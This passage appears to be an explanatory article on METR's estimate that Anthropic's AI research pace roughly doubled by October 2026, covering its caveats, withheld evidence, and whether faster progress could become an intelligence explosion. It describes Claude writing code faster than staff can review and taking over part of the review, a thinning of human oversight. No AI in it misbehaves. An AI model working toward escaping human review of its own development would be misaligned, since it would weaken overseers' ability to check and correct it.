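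METR lists several reasons its estimate of 1.9 times could be wrong. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where models improve fastest, so the gain in real research ability may be smaller. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, which METR used for comparison, may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 percent higher, the estimate falls to about 1.6. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

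The argument's most serious weakness is that other people can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

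METR has some independence from the companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though they give it free use of their models. Its staff also hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so they are less likely to have seen what they hoped to see. Its estimate deserves more weight than the employees' polls or the share of code that Claude writes, but it is still a rough figure of a factor of two at one company, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3.

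### From a faster pace to an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep raising the pace of further progress, so a single doubling of the pace isn't enough. If Anthropic continues to make two years' worth of progress each year, it will make six years' worth in the next three. Suppose instead that every year's worth of progress adds half of the old pace to the current one. Anthropic would then make about fourteen years' worth in three years and end up at nine times the old pace. METR's estimate for October 2026 is consistent with both cases, and only later measurements can show which is closer to the truth.

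This is much easier to find out with AI models than with brains. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, while three generations of embryo selection would take most of a century. Machines that take over AI research will also be able to edit, copy and discard models, so they won't face the main obstacles that have stopped people from improving brains.

Testing an idea on a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and 30,000 AI agents have to share the available supply. METR found no evidence that limits on computing power, data or new methods would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its conclusion.

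People can be a bottleneck too. At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than the staff can review it, and the company has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. Anthropic has handed part of the reviewing to Claude. It tested this automatic reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website, which helps but still leaves people to find the rest.

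Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic describes this as a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5 percent, and people take as long over it as before, research can go at most twenty times as fast, however many copies of a model do the rest. That would still be far faster than anything METR found. For a larger speedup, models would have to become good at choosing what to work on. When Anthropic's researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about one time in five.
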